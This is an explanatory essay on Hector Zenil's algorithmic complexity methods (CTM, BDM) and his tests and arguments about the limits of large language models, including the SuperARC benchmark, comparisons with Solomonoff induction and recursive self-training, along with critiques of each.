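# Hector Zenil on algorithmic complexity and the limits of large language models

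## Zenil and the theory of shortest programs

Hector Zenil is a computer scientist who works on algorithmic information theory, a field that measures the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. He has recently applied the theory to large language models, arguing that they compress text by its statistics and do not reliably find the short programs that explain their data. He thinks they would have to build and test explicit models, such as programs or equations, to reach general intelligence or improve themselves without limit.

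Zenil is a senior lecturer and associate professor at King's College London. His university profile, *Dr Hector Zenil*, lists earlier posts at Oxford, Cambridge, the Alan Turing Institute and the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, where he led the Algorithmic Dynamics Lab. According to his website, he is the sole founder and chief executive of Oxford Immune Algorithmics, a medical technology company that trades as Algocyte. He founded it in 2018, according to Creative Destruction Lab's *Hector Zenil*. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026), which sets out much of his case, lists the company as his first affiliation. He also helped develop the methods he recommends to AI developers, so he has a professional stake in their adoption.

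### Complexity, probability and prediction

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, or its algorithmic complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts:

K(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}

Here U is a fixed universal computer and |p| is the length of program p. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because a one-line loop prints them. A typical sequence of coin flips has a complexity close to its own length, because a program can only print it by listing the flips.

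No general procedure can compute K exactly. In *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, the Dutch computer scientist Paul Vitányi (2020) reproduces the standard proof, which runs roughly as follows. Suppose some program could compute K. Then a small program could search for the first string with a complexity of at least a million bits and print it. That small program needs to contain little more than the number "one million", so the string would have a short description, which contradicts its high complexity. One can, however, approach K from above by running every program up to a certain length for longer and longer, and keeping the shortest one that has printed x so far. The estimate falls towards K, but in general nobody can tell when it has reached it.

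The digits of pi show how algorithmic complexity differs from a statistical measure. Shannon entropy, the usual statistical measure, depends only on how often symbols occur. Each digit of pi apparently turns up one time in ten, and each pair one time in a hundred. A frequency count therefore gives pi the maximum entropy, about 3.32 bits per digit, and ordinary file compressors, which look for repeats, find none to exploit. Yet a short program can print any number of digits. Zenil (2020), in *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity*, illustrates this by comparing probabilities. The chance of typing the first 2,400 digits at random is 1 in 10^2400, or about 2^-7973. If a program for pi takes, say, 1,000 bits, the chance of producing it by coin flips is 2^-1000, which is tiny but far greater.

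Algorithmic probability turns that comparison into a definition. Feed a universal computer random bits, and the probability that it outputs x is

m(x) = the sum of 2^-|p| over all programs p that output x

The definition requires that no valid program be the beginning of another, which keeps the total from exceeding one. The coding theorem, which Leonid Levin proved in the 1970s, relates the two quantities: K(x) = -log2 m(x) + O(1), where O(1) is an error that stays below some constant for every x. Random programs therefore produce a string often if it has a short program, and rarely if it doesn't.

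Solomonoff induction, named after Ray Solomonoff, uses the same weights for prediction. It takes every program whose output agrees with the data so far, gives each one of length L a weight of 2^-L, and averages their predictions for the next symbol. If a 10-bit program and a 15-bit program both fit the data but disagree about what follows, the shorter one gets 32 times the weight. The method discards programs that new data contradict. Like K, it is uncomputable, so anyone using it has to approximate it.

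### Estimating complexity with small machines

Zenil's main approximation is the Coding Theorem Method (CTM), which uses the coding theorem to infer a string's complexity from how often random programs output it. Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012) applied the method to Turing machines with five internal states and two symbols in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a small table of rules, and there are 22^10, or about 26.6 trillion, possible tables of this size.

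The researchers run each machine on a blank tape. If it halts, they count the string on the stretch of tape it has visited. If it is still running after a set number of steps, they discard it. No four-state machine that halts runs for more than 107 steps, so they can safely stop there. Five-state machines can run far longer (one halts after 47,176,870 steps), so the researchers set a cut-off of 500 based on their judgement of how much loss was acceptable in the sample. They then divide each string's count by the number of machines that halted to get its frequency, D(x), and calculate CTM(x) = -log2 D(x). The team used symmetries to avoid running most of the machines. The results cover every binary string of up to 11 digits and most of those with 12 to 16.

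In the review, Zenil prints the earlier table for three-state machines. The string 0000 has a frequency of 0.000968 and so a CTM value of about 10.0 bits, while 0011 has a frequency of 0.000321 and a value of 11.6 bits. The method ranks 0000 as simpler, as it should. But ten bits is a lot for a string of four digits, so the values make more sense as a ranking than as the lengths of actual programs.

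Anything much longer is out of reach for CTM, since the number of machines explodes with their size. Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy*, extend it with the Block Decomposition Method (BDM). It cuts a long object into blocks short enough for the CTM table, looks up each distinct block once, and adds a small charge for repeats:

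BDM(x) = the sum, over distinct blocks, of CTM(block) + log2(number of times the block occurs)

If a block has an estimated complexity of c bits and occurs four times, describing all four occurrences takes c + log2 4 = c + 2 bits, whereas four separate descriptions would take 4c bits. This is because a program that can already print the block needs only the number 4 to print it four times.

### Flipping bits to look for causes

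Algorithmic information dynamics (AID) measures how an object's estimated algorithmic complexity changes when part of the object is altered. In *An Algorithmic Information Calculus for Causal Discovery and Reprogramming Systems*, Zenil, Kiani and colleagues (2017) use the example of 01 repeated 35 times, which the program "print 01 thirty-five times" generates. Changing the twenty-fourth digit from 1 to 0 requires a longer program, such as "print 01 eleven times, then 00, then 01 twenty-three times". A random string of 70 digits has no short program either before or after such a change.

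BDM reflects this difference. The regular string divides into seven identical blocks of ten digits, so its estimate is c + log2 7, or about c + 2.8 bits. The flip changes one block to 0100010101 and leaves the other six as they were. The estimate is now c + log2 6 plus the complexity of the new block, so it rises by nearly that block's full complexity. In a random string with seven different blocks, the flip replaces one complex block with another, and the estimate hardly changes.

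Doing this for every digit of a string, or every link in a network, ranks the parts by how much the short description depends on them. Zenil offers the ranking as evidence about causes because he treats the shortest program as the most likely candidate for the mechanism that generated the data. In *Algorithmic Causal Deconvolution of Intertwined Data and Networks by Generating Mechanism*, Zenil, Kiani and colleagues (2018) use the idea to separate data from two sources, assuming that regions from one mechanism will need programs of the same length. They say they build on Judea Pearl's calculus of interventions, a method for reasoning about what would happen if an experimenter forced a variable to take some value.

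But flipping a digit in a recording does not change the system that produced it. Different mechanisms can also produce identical data, and the real one need not be the shortest. So the ranking provides hypotheses that need outside checks. The 2017 paper attempted such checks by comparing its results with laboratory data on the genes of *E. coli* and of immune cells. Zenil and colleagues make a similar point in 2026, writing that they do not use AID as "a claim that algorithmic complexity alone identifies causal truth", and that identifying a cause takes further assumptions or interventions.

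### The dispute over the estimates

All of this depends on CTM, which ignores the O(1) term in the coding theorem. Vitányi, who co-wrote a standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, thinks this is fatal as things stand. The theorem's proof uses a complicated decoding machine, and the constant has to include the length of that machine's description, which he puts at much more than 100 bits. CTM reports complexities under about 20 bits for short strings, so an error term that large could swamp them. He concludes that the method is "only suggestive and can not be proved correct".

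His other objection concerns the choice of machine. The invariance theorem says that changing the reference computer shifts K by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. The theorem holds only for "optimal" machines, and a machine can be universal without being optimal. Vitányi describes one that accepts only programs written out twice in a row, which doubles the complexity of every string. Even restricting the choice to optimal machines doesn't settle the complexity of a single short string. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) points out that for any string, some optimal machine gives it a complexity of zero.

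In a review that is partly a rebuttal of Vitányi, Zenil concedes that CTM and BDM come with no proof that the reference machine is optimal, that the constant is under control, or that the rankings are robust. He argues that file compressors, the usual alternative, are worse because they also have an unknown constant, and the popular ones detect only repetition, so they miss the regularities that distinguish Kolmogorov complexity from entropy. They sort 12-bit strings into only two to four groups, whereas CTM distinguishes 36. Vitányi had defended compressors on the ground that natural data contain no complicated mathematical constructs like pi, but Zenil replies that such constructs are everywhere in science. His empirical argument is that Turing machines, cellular automata (rows of cells that update by a local rule) and Post tag systems, a third model of computation, produce similar rankings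 of short strings and agree best on the most frequent ones. He suggests that the machines that break this pattern were designed to do so.

Leyva-Acosta, Acuña Yeomans and Hernandez-Quiroz (2024), in *An additively optimal interpreter for approximating Kolmogorov prefix complexity*, tested that suggestion with a small programming language, IMP2, which they proved to be optimal. They ran every program of up to 40 bits, about 2.2 trillion, and compared the resulting CTM values with those from Turing machines. The rank correlation was 0.85 over all strings of up to six digits but zero among strings of equal length, so the overall figure reflected only the fact that longer strings are rarer on both kinds of machine. The zero is slightly weaker evidence of disagreement than it looks, because IMP2 ranks strings almost in numerical order, while the Turing machines produce a string and its negation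 equally often, and two such rankings are bound to be uncorrelated. Still, IMP2 was not designed to disagree with the Turing machines. Within IMP2, CTM values did track the length of the shortest program found, with a correlation of about 0.92 even among strings of equal length. CTM therefore seems to be a decent guide to complexity relative to one machine, but how far a ranking of short strings carries over to another machine is much less certain.

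BDM has difficulties of its own because it divides strings into blocks. If the blocks do not overlap, shuffling them leaves the estimate unchanged, even when the shuffle destroys an obvious pattern. Overlapping blocks fix this but lead BDM to overcount. Zenil and colleagues give the example of an alternating string of 18 digits, divided into overlapping blocks of 12. BDM assigns 26.99 bits to each of the two distinct blocks, 010101010101 and 101010101010, and adds a little for repeats, for a total of 57.6. The second block is the first with its 0s and 1s swapped. Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues, including Zenil, acknowledge in *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation* (2026) that BDM treats distinct blocks as unrelated even when a short program turns one into the other. Their revised version can describe a block by reference to another, but finding the best set of references is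 NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case, and they offer only a roadmap for implementation.

BDM also loses much of the advantage for which Zenil recommends it when it is applied to large objects. With a fixed CTM table, an object's BDM value approaches its Shannon block entropy, which is a frequency count, as the object gets longer. BDM can still pick out local structure, but this limitation is relevant to every use of it, including SuperARC, Zenil's test of language models.

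### What next-token training rewards

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Training adjusts the model to assign higher probability to the tokens that came next. The penalty for each token is -log2 of the probability the model assigned it, so a token with probability 1/2 has a penalty of one bit and a token with probability 1/8 has a penalty of three. The average penalty is the cross-entropy loss.

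Write P for the distribution of the data and Q for the model's. Since -log2 Q = -log2 P + log2(P/Q), averaging over the data gives

expected loss = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

The first term is the entropy of the data, which no model can change. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model is from the data. It is zero when Q matches P and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the data's distribution. For example, a coin that lands heads three times in four has an entropy of 0.81 bits per toss. A model that assigns equal probability to heads and tails has a loss of 1 bit per toss, and the extra 0.19 is the divergence.

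That formula does not include program length. Two models that give the same probabilities have the same loss, even if one uses an enormous table and the other runs ten lines of code. Solomonoff's mixture, by contrast, gives more weight to the ten-line program. Learning such a program can still lower the loss. On the digits of pi, a model that has learned only the digit frequencies has a loss of 3.32 bits per digit, while one that has learned to compute the digits has a loss of zero. Zenil and colleagues accept that a network may learn an algorithm internally, but they deny that the likelihood objective by itself amounts to Solomonoff induction. Whether trained models come to approximate it anyway is disputed.

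## The SuperARC test of language models

Zenil and three co-authors designed SuperARC to test whether language models look for short programs. The researchers give a model a sequence of digits, ask for a formula or code that reproduces it, and measure whether the answer is simpler than the sequence. They released a preprint in March 2025, and *Nature Communications* published the final version in June 2026.

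The test rests on the idea that understanding something requires compressing it. In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026) argue that anyone who understands a set of observations can reduce them to a compact model, which must reproduce the observations and predict new ones. In their example, Newtonian mechanics described the motions of the planets compactly but needed patches for anomalies such as the precession of Mercury's orbit, while general relativity covered the motions and the anomalies with one set of equations.

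Prediction and compression are also mathematically linked. A gambler who can predict a sequence's digits can multiply a stake by betting on them, and can use the same predictions to write the sequence in fewer bits. The researchers consider compression necessary for comprehension but do not equate it with intelligence. They accept that a system could excel at SuperARC and still lack common sense.

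### The tasks

For the simplest task, the team asked Chronos, TimeGPT-1 and Lag-Llama, which are specialised forecasting models rather than chatbots, to predict the last digit of binary sequences. Some sequences were random. Others were "climbers", strings that are unusually long for their estimated complexity, such as a long run of alternating 0s and 1s. Lag-Llama got 70% of the climbers right, while the other two barely reached the 50% expected from guessing. All three did about as well as chance on the random strings. The team used CTM and BDM as the gold standard, although it had also used them to pick out the climbers.

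In the free-form task, chatbots including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek could give any formula, algorithm or Python script that reproduced a sequence of integers. The sequences had three levels of complexity: patterns that a person would easily recognise, sequences from longer recursive formulas, and random-looking ones. As complexity rose, the answers became longer and less compressible, until they tended to contain the sequence itself. To test originality, the researchers also asked for several different solutions to the same sequence, and the models relied heavily on known sequences such as the Fibonacci numbers.

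In the coding task, ChatGPT alone wrote programs in seven languages, from Python to ArnoldC, a joke language made of lines from Arnold Schwarzenegger's films. Most of the correct programs simply printed the sequence. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, made no difference. Mathematica did better than the other languages at medium complexity because it has many well-known sequences built in.

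In the scored version, SuperARC-seq, models must give a formula for each of 100 binary and 90 integer sequences. The published ranking uses only the binary sequences.

### The score and the results

The researchers sort the answers into four kinds. An answer is incorrect if it does not reproduce the sequence exactly. A copy prints the sequence as given. A position list says where the 1s are, so for 0100100 it would be "positions 2 and 5". Any other correct answer counts as a real model. The score is

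φ = d1·r1 + d2·r2/10 + d3·r3/100

where r1, r2 and r3 are the shares of all answers that are real models, position lists and copies. Each d is a number between 0 and 1 that measures compression. To get it, the researchers divide the sequence's normalised BDM value by the formula's, apply the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which squeezes any positive ratio into that range, and take the harmonic mean over answers of the same kind.

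ChatGPT-4.5 gave correct position lists for all 100 sequences, with a d2 of 0.419, so its score was 0.419/10 = 0.042. No language model scored higher. An older version of Gemini gave 100 copies with a d3 of 0.762, for a score of 0.762/100 = 0.008.

| System | Real models | Position lists | Copies | Incorrect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI/BDM/CTM | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
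| Claude 3.7 | 0% | 81% | 0% | 19% | 0.033 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| Gemini (older version) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5, Grok 4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

The weights affect the ranking far more than the compression does. Gemini's 0.762 is tanh(1), the value for an answer exactly as complex as the sequence, as expected for a copy. ChatGPT-4.5's 0.419 corresponds to a ratio of about 0.45, so its formulas were more than twice as complex as the sequences they described. ChatGPT-4.5 came first only because a position list counts ten times as much as a copy.

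Fifteen of the 28 language models, mostly the newer ones, got every answer wrong. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues interpret this as regression. ChatGPT-5 improved on ChatGPT-4.5 in benchmarks designed around human abilities but fell to zero on SuperARC, and they infer that their test captures a more fundamental ability. Scores rose substantially when they included the integer sequences. They attribute the rise to the models matching familiar sequences to memorized formulas, so they excluded the integers. In their view, language models "only produce or retrieve models for sequences that were seen" in training.

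### Why did the newer models score zero?

Doubts about BDM cannot explain the zeros, because the test marks an answer incorrect only when its output does not match the sequence. But copying a short string of 0s and 1s is trivial, and ChatGPT-4o-Mini, a small, old model, did it 100 times out of 100. ChatGPT-5.2 is unlikely to have lost that ability.

The newer models may instead have attempted a real formula and got a digit wrong. A failed attempt scores zero, while a copy scores up to 0.01, so a model that switched from copying to attempting formulas would appear to have regressed. Alternatively, the scoring procedure may not have recognised the form of the answers. Offering wrong formulas without checking them would be a real weakness, but a different one from being unable to find patterns.

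The test conditions make this hard to judge. The researchers used the simplest possible prompts and gave no examples, to avoid helping the models. The main article includes the prompt for the coding task, which forbids explanations, comments and notes, but not the prompt for the scored test. It also does not specify whether the models could run their code before answering, although its description of them as using "standard autoregressive decoding and finite context windows" suggests that they could not. The researchers checked that the scores were stable by repeatedly drawing random samples from the 100 sequences. This shows that the result does not depend on a few unusual sequences, but every sample reused the same answers, so the check could not have revealed a problem with the prompt or the marking.

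Test conditions can greatly change a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar interactive environment. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Repeating SuperARC while letting the models test their formulas, and asking them to fall back on a copy if they found nothing better, would show how much of the result comes from the setup.

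### Copies, perfect scores and the yardstick

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues call printing a sequence "synonymous with not understanding" it. That is reasonable for a sequence with an obvious rule, but most binary strings have no rule to find. There are 2^n strings of n digits and fewer than 2^(n-10) programs shorter than n - 10 bits. So fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program that saves more than ten bits, and for the rest, printing the string is close to the best possible answer. The same is true of the free-form task, where, according to the theory, answers to random-looking sequences will contain the sequence.

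The researchers object that a copy of a sequence cannot predict its next digit. That is true, but if the sequence is random, nothing else can either. They write that algorithmic information theory "can accurately predict (rather than guess) the sequence, regardless of the string's complexity". This is wrong for coin flips, on which Solomonoff induction does no better than chance in the long run.

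The perfect score in the top row of the table was not measured in the same way as the others. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, uses Solomonoff induction to choose its actions. It is uncomputable, so nobody can run it. The researchers write that CTM and BDM "would achieve perfect scores" and that they excel "by design". CTM already stores small programs that output each short string, so it can answer by looking one up. Lookup is a legitimate way to find a program, but it makes CTM an odd standard to use when faulting language models for retrieval.

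The test also uses BDM to measure compression, and normalisation creates a further problem. Normalisation rescales each value so that 0 is the lowest possible for an object of that size and 1 is the highest. This removes the effect of length, but Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a string. The shortest program for a long string contains almost no redundancy, since otherwise a shorter one would exist, so its normalised complexity should be close to 1. The sequence's value cannot exceed 1, so if BDM measured complexity perfectly, the best answer would have a ratio of sequence value to program value of about 1 at most, and a d of about 0.76. The ratio would be much lower for a very regular sequence, and 0 for a string of zeros. The researchers, however, expect the best compression to push the ratio above 1. The flaw hardly affects the published ranking,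 because only Claude 3.5 and Llama 4 Scout produced any real models, seven between them, but it would matter for a language model that was good at the task.

They give several reasons for trusting BDM here. They argue that their conclusions depend on broad failures rather than fine distinctions in complexity, which is fair, particularly for the zeros. They also say that most failures occur on short sequences, where BDM is most accurate. But they justify the normalisation in the same paper on the grounds that complexity estimates "are less reliable for short sequences". The second statement is supported by the evidence that CTM rankings of equally long strings can change completely from one machine to another. Finally, they say that the baseline finds programs by systematic enumeration, without relying on BDM, and leads to similar conclusions. But CTM uses the same enumeration, so the baseline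 is not an independent check.

The ranking also contains no human score. The researchers do not necessarily expect people to do well on such tests, though they say people could in principle solve the tasks given unlimited time. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the full range of human abilities and conclude that the models are far from it. It is difficult to say how far a score of 0.042 is from the human range without knowing how people would do under the same conditions.

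### ARC-AGI and the C-test

Leaving out the integer sequences removed the results most favourable to the models. Memorisation probably explains part of the models' better scores on these sequences, since a model trained on the Fibonacci numbers can identify them without working out the rule. But many of the integer sequences had short formulas, while most short binary strings do not, so a model that inferred rules would also have done better on the integers. Testing models on sequences with newly invented rules would help distinguish the two explanations.

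José Hernández-Orallo, who co-created a test of this kind in 1998, has tried something close to that. His original C-test (the C stood for comprehension) used letter series generated by short programs. Each series had to be "unquestionable", meaning that no program of similar length would continue it differently. The series a, b, b, c, c fails because "the nth letter n times" continues with c, but "one a, then each letter twice" continues with d.

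Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, criticises SuperARC for having no such requirement, for using a fixed set of mostly binary sequences, and for treating shared cultural knowledge as contamination. He is not surprised that models respond to such a narrow test by printing the sequence. He is promoting a rival test, but his criticisms are substantive. The criticism about rival continuations affects SuperARC's claim to measure prediction more than it affects the scoring, because the scored test requires models to produce only the digits already shown.

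His new version, C-test ONE, uses a language model to generate patterns that combine recall with transformation, such as the weekdays in reverse order, alternating with the months. An examinee has to supply the next five terms. The difficulty of an item is the number of bits needed to describe the pattern to a small reference model, plus the logarithm of the number of steps the model needs to work out the answer.

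With Qwen3-14B as the reference, 51 of the 151 generated items passed every check. Across twelve models, success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of -0.79. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated success rate stayed above two-thirds up to 129 bits and dropped below one-third at 190. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 69 and 105 bits. Models that did well also tended to score highly on a general index of AI capabilities (a correlation of 0.76), so this test shows no sign of the split that SuperARC found between performance on ordinary benchmarks and inference from sequences. The sample is small, however, and the items were designed to draw on the knowledge that SuperARC is designed to exclude. The models also tended to fail on items that required many transformations and little recall, which favours Zenil's view.

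SuperARC can also be compared with the ARC-AGI series, which began with puzzles about coloured grids. According to King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025), the series inspired SuperARC. Zenil's team say that ARC's fixed questions could leak into training data, whereas SuperARC can easily generate new ones. However, the team's published scores also come from a fixed list of sequences. Hernández-Orallo objects that people designed most of ARC's questions by hand and calibrated them against human performance, and that several versions have already saturated.

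The latest scores support his view. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8% and 97.72%. These models are newer than any in the SuperARC ranking, so the comparison is indirect. Still, a system that works out the rules of an unfamiliar environment and uses them to plan does much of what SuperARC's premise requires for comprehension. ARC Prize cautions that a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 does not prove AGI.

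### A theorem that nobody had proved

Mathematics also provides a direct counterexample to the claim that language models only retrieve what they have seen. In December 2026, Google DeepMind released a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which concerns number systems called quadratic fields. Imaginary quadratic fields come from adding the square root of a negative number to the ordinary fractions. Factorisation into primes can fail to be unique there. With the square root of -5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √-5)(1 - √-5). The class group measures this failure, and its 5-torsion subgroup contains the elements whose fifth power is the identity. The theorem states that the average size of this subgroup across imaginary quadratic fields is exactly 2, as Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted in 1984 (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old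 Maths Conjecture*).

A team of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 generated the arguments with one human collaborator, the mathematician Carlo Pagano. Mathematicians had proved the corresponding result for 3 in 1971, but for 5 they could not even show that the average was finite, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). The agents also wrote the main theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and the proofs passed without added axioms.

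No training set contained this proof, so systems built on language models can do more than retrieve known solutions. That refutes the general form of the claim, including the SuperARC paper's suggestion that models cannot construct a non-trivial solution to a new problem. The proof does not show that they are good at inferring rules from data, because Cohen and Lenstra had already supplied the statement to prove. It also does not show what a single model can do with a short binary string and a terse prompt.

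The proof also does not refute the paper's conclusion that further progress "can only be achieved in combination with symbolic approaches". Lean is a symbolic system, and another DeepMind project, AlphaProof Nexus, shows how useful it can be to combine one with a language model. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, the model proposes proof steps in Lean, the compiler checks them, and any error messages go back to the model for its next attempt. The system solved open problems for a few hundred dollars each. The Decoder contrasts it with a recent OpenAI solution in which the model may have worked through the whole chain of logic in natural language alone.

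If so, the word "only" is too strong, at least for systems that use formal checkers. But Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues define symbolic approaches much more broadly, to include document retrieval, agentic workflows, guardrails and even long context windows. Nearly every leading AI system now uses at least one of these, so it is hard to think of a success that would count against their conclusion.

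## Next-token training and the limits of self-improvement

The 2026 paper by Zenil and colleagues on Solomonoff induction argues that training a model to predict the next token does not make it a Solomonoff predictor. It separately argues that a model cannot improve itself just by training on its own output, so the runaway self-improvement often called the singularity would need something more. The researchers have revised the paper several times since January 2026, and the current version claims less than the original.

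### What a good fit leaves open

The training loss depends only on how well a model's probabilities match the data. Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. "Print the even numbers" fits it and continues with 10. The formula 2n + (n - 1)(n - 2)(n - 3)(n - 4) also fits it, but continues with 34. Both rules therefore have the same loss on the first four numbers. Solomonoff induction would favour the even numbers because they need a shorter program.

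Even a correct continuation of a sequence would not show what produced it. Suppose one machine adds 2 to the last number on its tape, while another doubles the position it has reached. Both print the even numbers forever, and their programs are about equally short. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to intervene, for example by changing the last number from 8 to 9. The first machine will then print 11 and the second 10. Zenil and colleagues recommend searching for programs because a program makes testable predictions.

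Zenil and colleagues' argument about the loss is correct but narrow, because the loss is only one part of training. A network's architecture and data may also push it towards simple rules. In an experiment by Grau-Moya and colleagues that the paper cites, the training data are the outputs of random programs. The distribution the network is trained to match is then close to a Solomonoff mixture, and a perfect fit would reproduce it. Zenil and colleagues allow for such influences but attribute them to the learning system as a whole rather than to the loss. That leaves open whether models trained on ordinary text come close to Solomonoff induction.

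### Wan and Mei's construction

In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) claim to have proved that large language models approximate Solomonoff induction. Their proof turns a trained model into a family of programs. Arithmetic coding uses the model's predictions to compress a text x to about -log2 P(x) bits, where P(x) is the probability the model gives x. Each program contains the compressed text, the number of decoding steps and a random seed for generating a continuation.

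Adding up 2^-L over these programs gives a total, A(x). Solomonoff's total, M(x), covers every program whose output begins with x, so A(x) cannot exceed it. A lower training loss means shorter codes, which raise A(x) towards M(x). Wan and Mei then show that predicting the next token from A, after normalisation, gives the model's own prediction. They conclude that next-token prediction approximates Solomonoff induction.

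However, A can rise towards M and still be far below it. The same construction works for a predictor that treats every text as a series of coin flips. Its total also stays below M, and normalising that total gives the predictor's own predictions, but it has learned nothing. The construction also builds the model's weights into the reference computer, so the programs need not contain them. For a model with a billion 8-bit weights, a computer without them would need programs about 8 billion bits longer.

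Zenil and colleagues reply that a later version of Wan and Mei's paper explicitly assumes that the constructed total is close to Solomonoff's. They say this does not contradict their view, because the extra structure comes from the coding construction and the assumption, not from the loss. They are right about this, but the assumption could still be true of real models.

### Testing 26 models on small programs

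Zenil and colleagues therefore tested 26 open-weight checkpoints (saved versions of models) with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. Full Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so they used a class of 177,591 small programs that print sequences of 0s, 1s and 2s. Some repeat a symbol or a short pattern, while others compute each symbol from the previous one or two. Shorter programs get more weight, as in Solomonoff induction. "Print 1 for ever" is 3.58 bits long and gets about 117,000 times the weight of one of the longest programs, at 20.43 bits.

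The main test compares the models with the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) code, a simple predictor that estimates each symbol's probability from how often it has appeared so far. A mixture that includes KT with a weight of 0.10 gives every sequence at least a tenth of the probability that KT gives it. The mixture's total penalty can therefore exceed KT's by at most log2(10), or about 3.32 bits.

All 26 models exceeded that bound on their worst sequence of 24 symbols. The best model trailed KT by 4.5 bits, the median by 36.5 and the worst by 128. A shortfall of 36.5 bits means the model gave the sequence about one hundred-billionth of the probability KT gave it. Over 256 symbols, the three models nearest the bound levelled off at about 7 to 13 bits behind KT, while three others that the researchers followed to that length kept falling further behind.

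This is weaker evidence against Solomonoff induction than it looks, because the 3.32-bit bound comes entirely from giving KT a weight of 0.10. A weight of 0.001 would have raised the bound to 9.97 bits, and at least seven of the models would have passed at 24 symbols. The bound also doesn't depend on a preference for short programs. A mixture that weighted all 177,591 programs equally would satisfy it too, as long as KT kept its weight of 0.10.

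For a true Solomonoff predictor, the allowed shortfall is roughly the length of the shortest program for KT on the reference computer. If that program took 128 bits, or 16 bytes, even the worst shortfall at 24 symbols would be within the limit. A shortfall that grew forever would count against a model, but 256 symbols can provide only weak evidence of such growth. Zenil and colleagues themselves note that a model could satisfy a bound with a larger constant.

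They also measured the preference for short programs more directly, by checking how a model's losses vary with the length of the program that generates the sequence. On their scale, 0 matches the program-weighted mixture and 1 matches KT. The Qwen3.5 models fell from 1.42 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.08 at 27 billion, as if larger models were approaching the mixture, but the Gemma models rose from 0.70 at 2 billion to 1.63 at 31 billion. Putting a space after each digit removed the trend among Qwen models of up to 9 billion parameters and moved one Gemma model from 2.47 to -1.74. Results this sensitive to spacing are weak evidence about how the models reason. The researchers conclude that they have not established an effect of scale in either direction.

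### Comparison with an exact mixture

The 26 checkpoints included no frontier models, but Ozelim and Zenil (2026) tested 105 model configurations, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*. They enumerated all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions in a tiny programming language, so they could calculate exactly what a mixture of these programs, weighted towards short ones, would predict after each piece of evidence. The models had to either predict a hidden program's output for a new input, after seeing examples of its inputs and outputs, or continue a string bit by bit.

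Some models answered up to 92% of the queries correctly. But of the 46 models whose probabilities the researchers could read, 45 were further from the exact mixture than if they had given 0, 1 and "end" equal probability. Larger models gave more correct answers, but the researchers detected no link between size and closeness to the mixture. As more examples arrived, the models got about one previously solved task wrong for every two they newly solved. The exact mixture got one wrong for every nine and always recovered. Of the models' wrong answers, 41% copied an output from the examples, which suggests that the models were often matching patterns rather than finding rules.

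The exact mixture is a questionable standard, however. On the continuation task, it predicted the actual strings worse than the random typist did, with an average penalty of 2.65 bits per symbol against 1.59. The researchers had chosen strings to cover a range of lengths and complexities, so they were not typical outputs of random programs. In 39 of 80 runs, the language model predicted the strings better than the mixture did, so judging a model against the mixture could penalize it for accurate predictions.

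Predicting where a string ends accounts for 89% of the models' divergence from the mixture on that task. Even with the endings left out, 69 of the 80 runs were further from the mixture than the typist was. The gap is therefore real, but the prompts did not specify which programming language was in use or how to weight the programs, and Ozelim and Zenil accept that a model could differ from their mixture without being irrational. The models also did better with more evidence. On the task with inputs and outputs, only one of 81 runs beat the typist when averaged over all stages, but 25 did once the models had seen at least seven examples. Most of those 25 came from the newest model families.

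### Training on one's own output

The argument about self-improvement does not depend on Solomonoff induction. In recursive self-training, each generation of a model is trained on the output of the previous one. The loss is lowest when the new model matches that output, so a perfect learner reproduces its predecessor exactly. Real training uses a finite sample, which introduces random changes, but nothing in the process identifies which changes are improvements.

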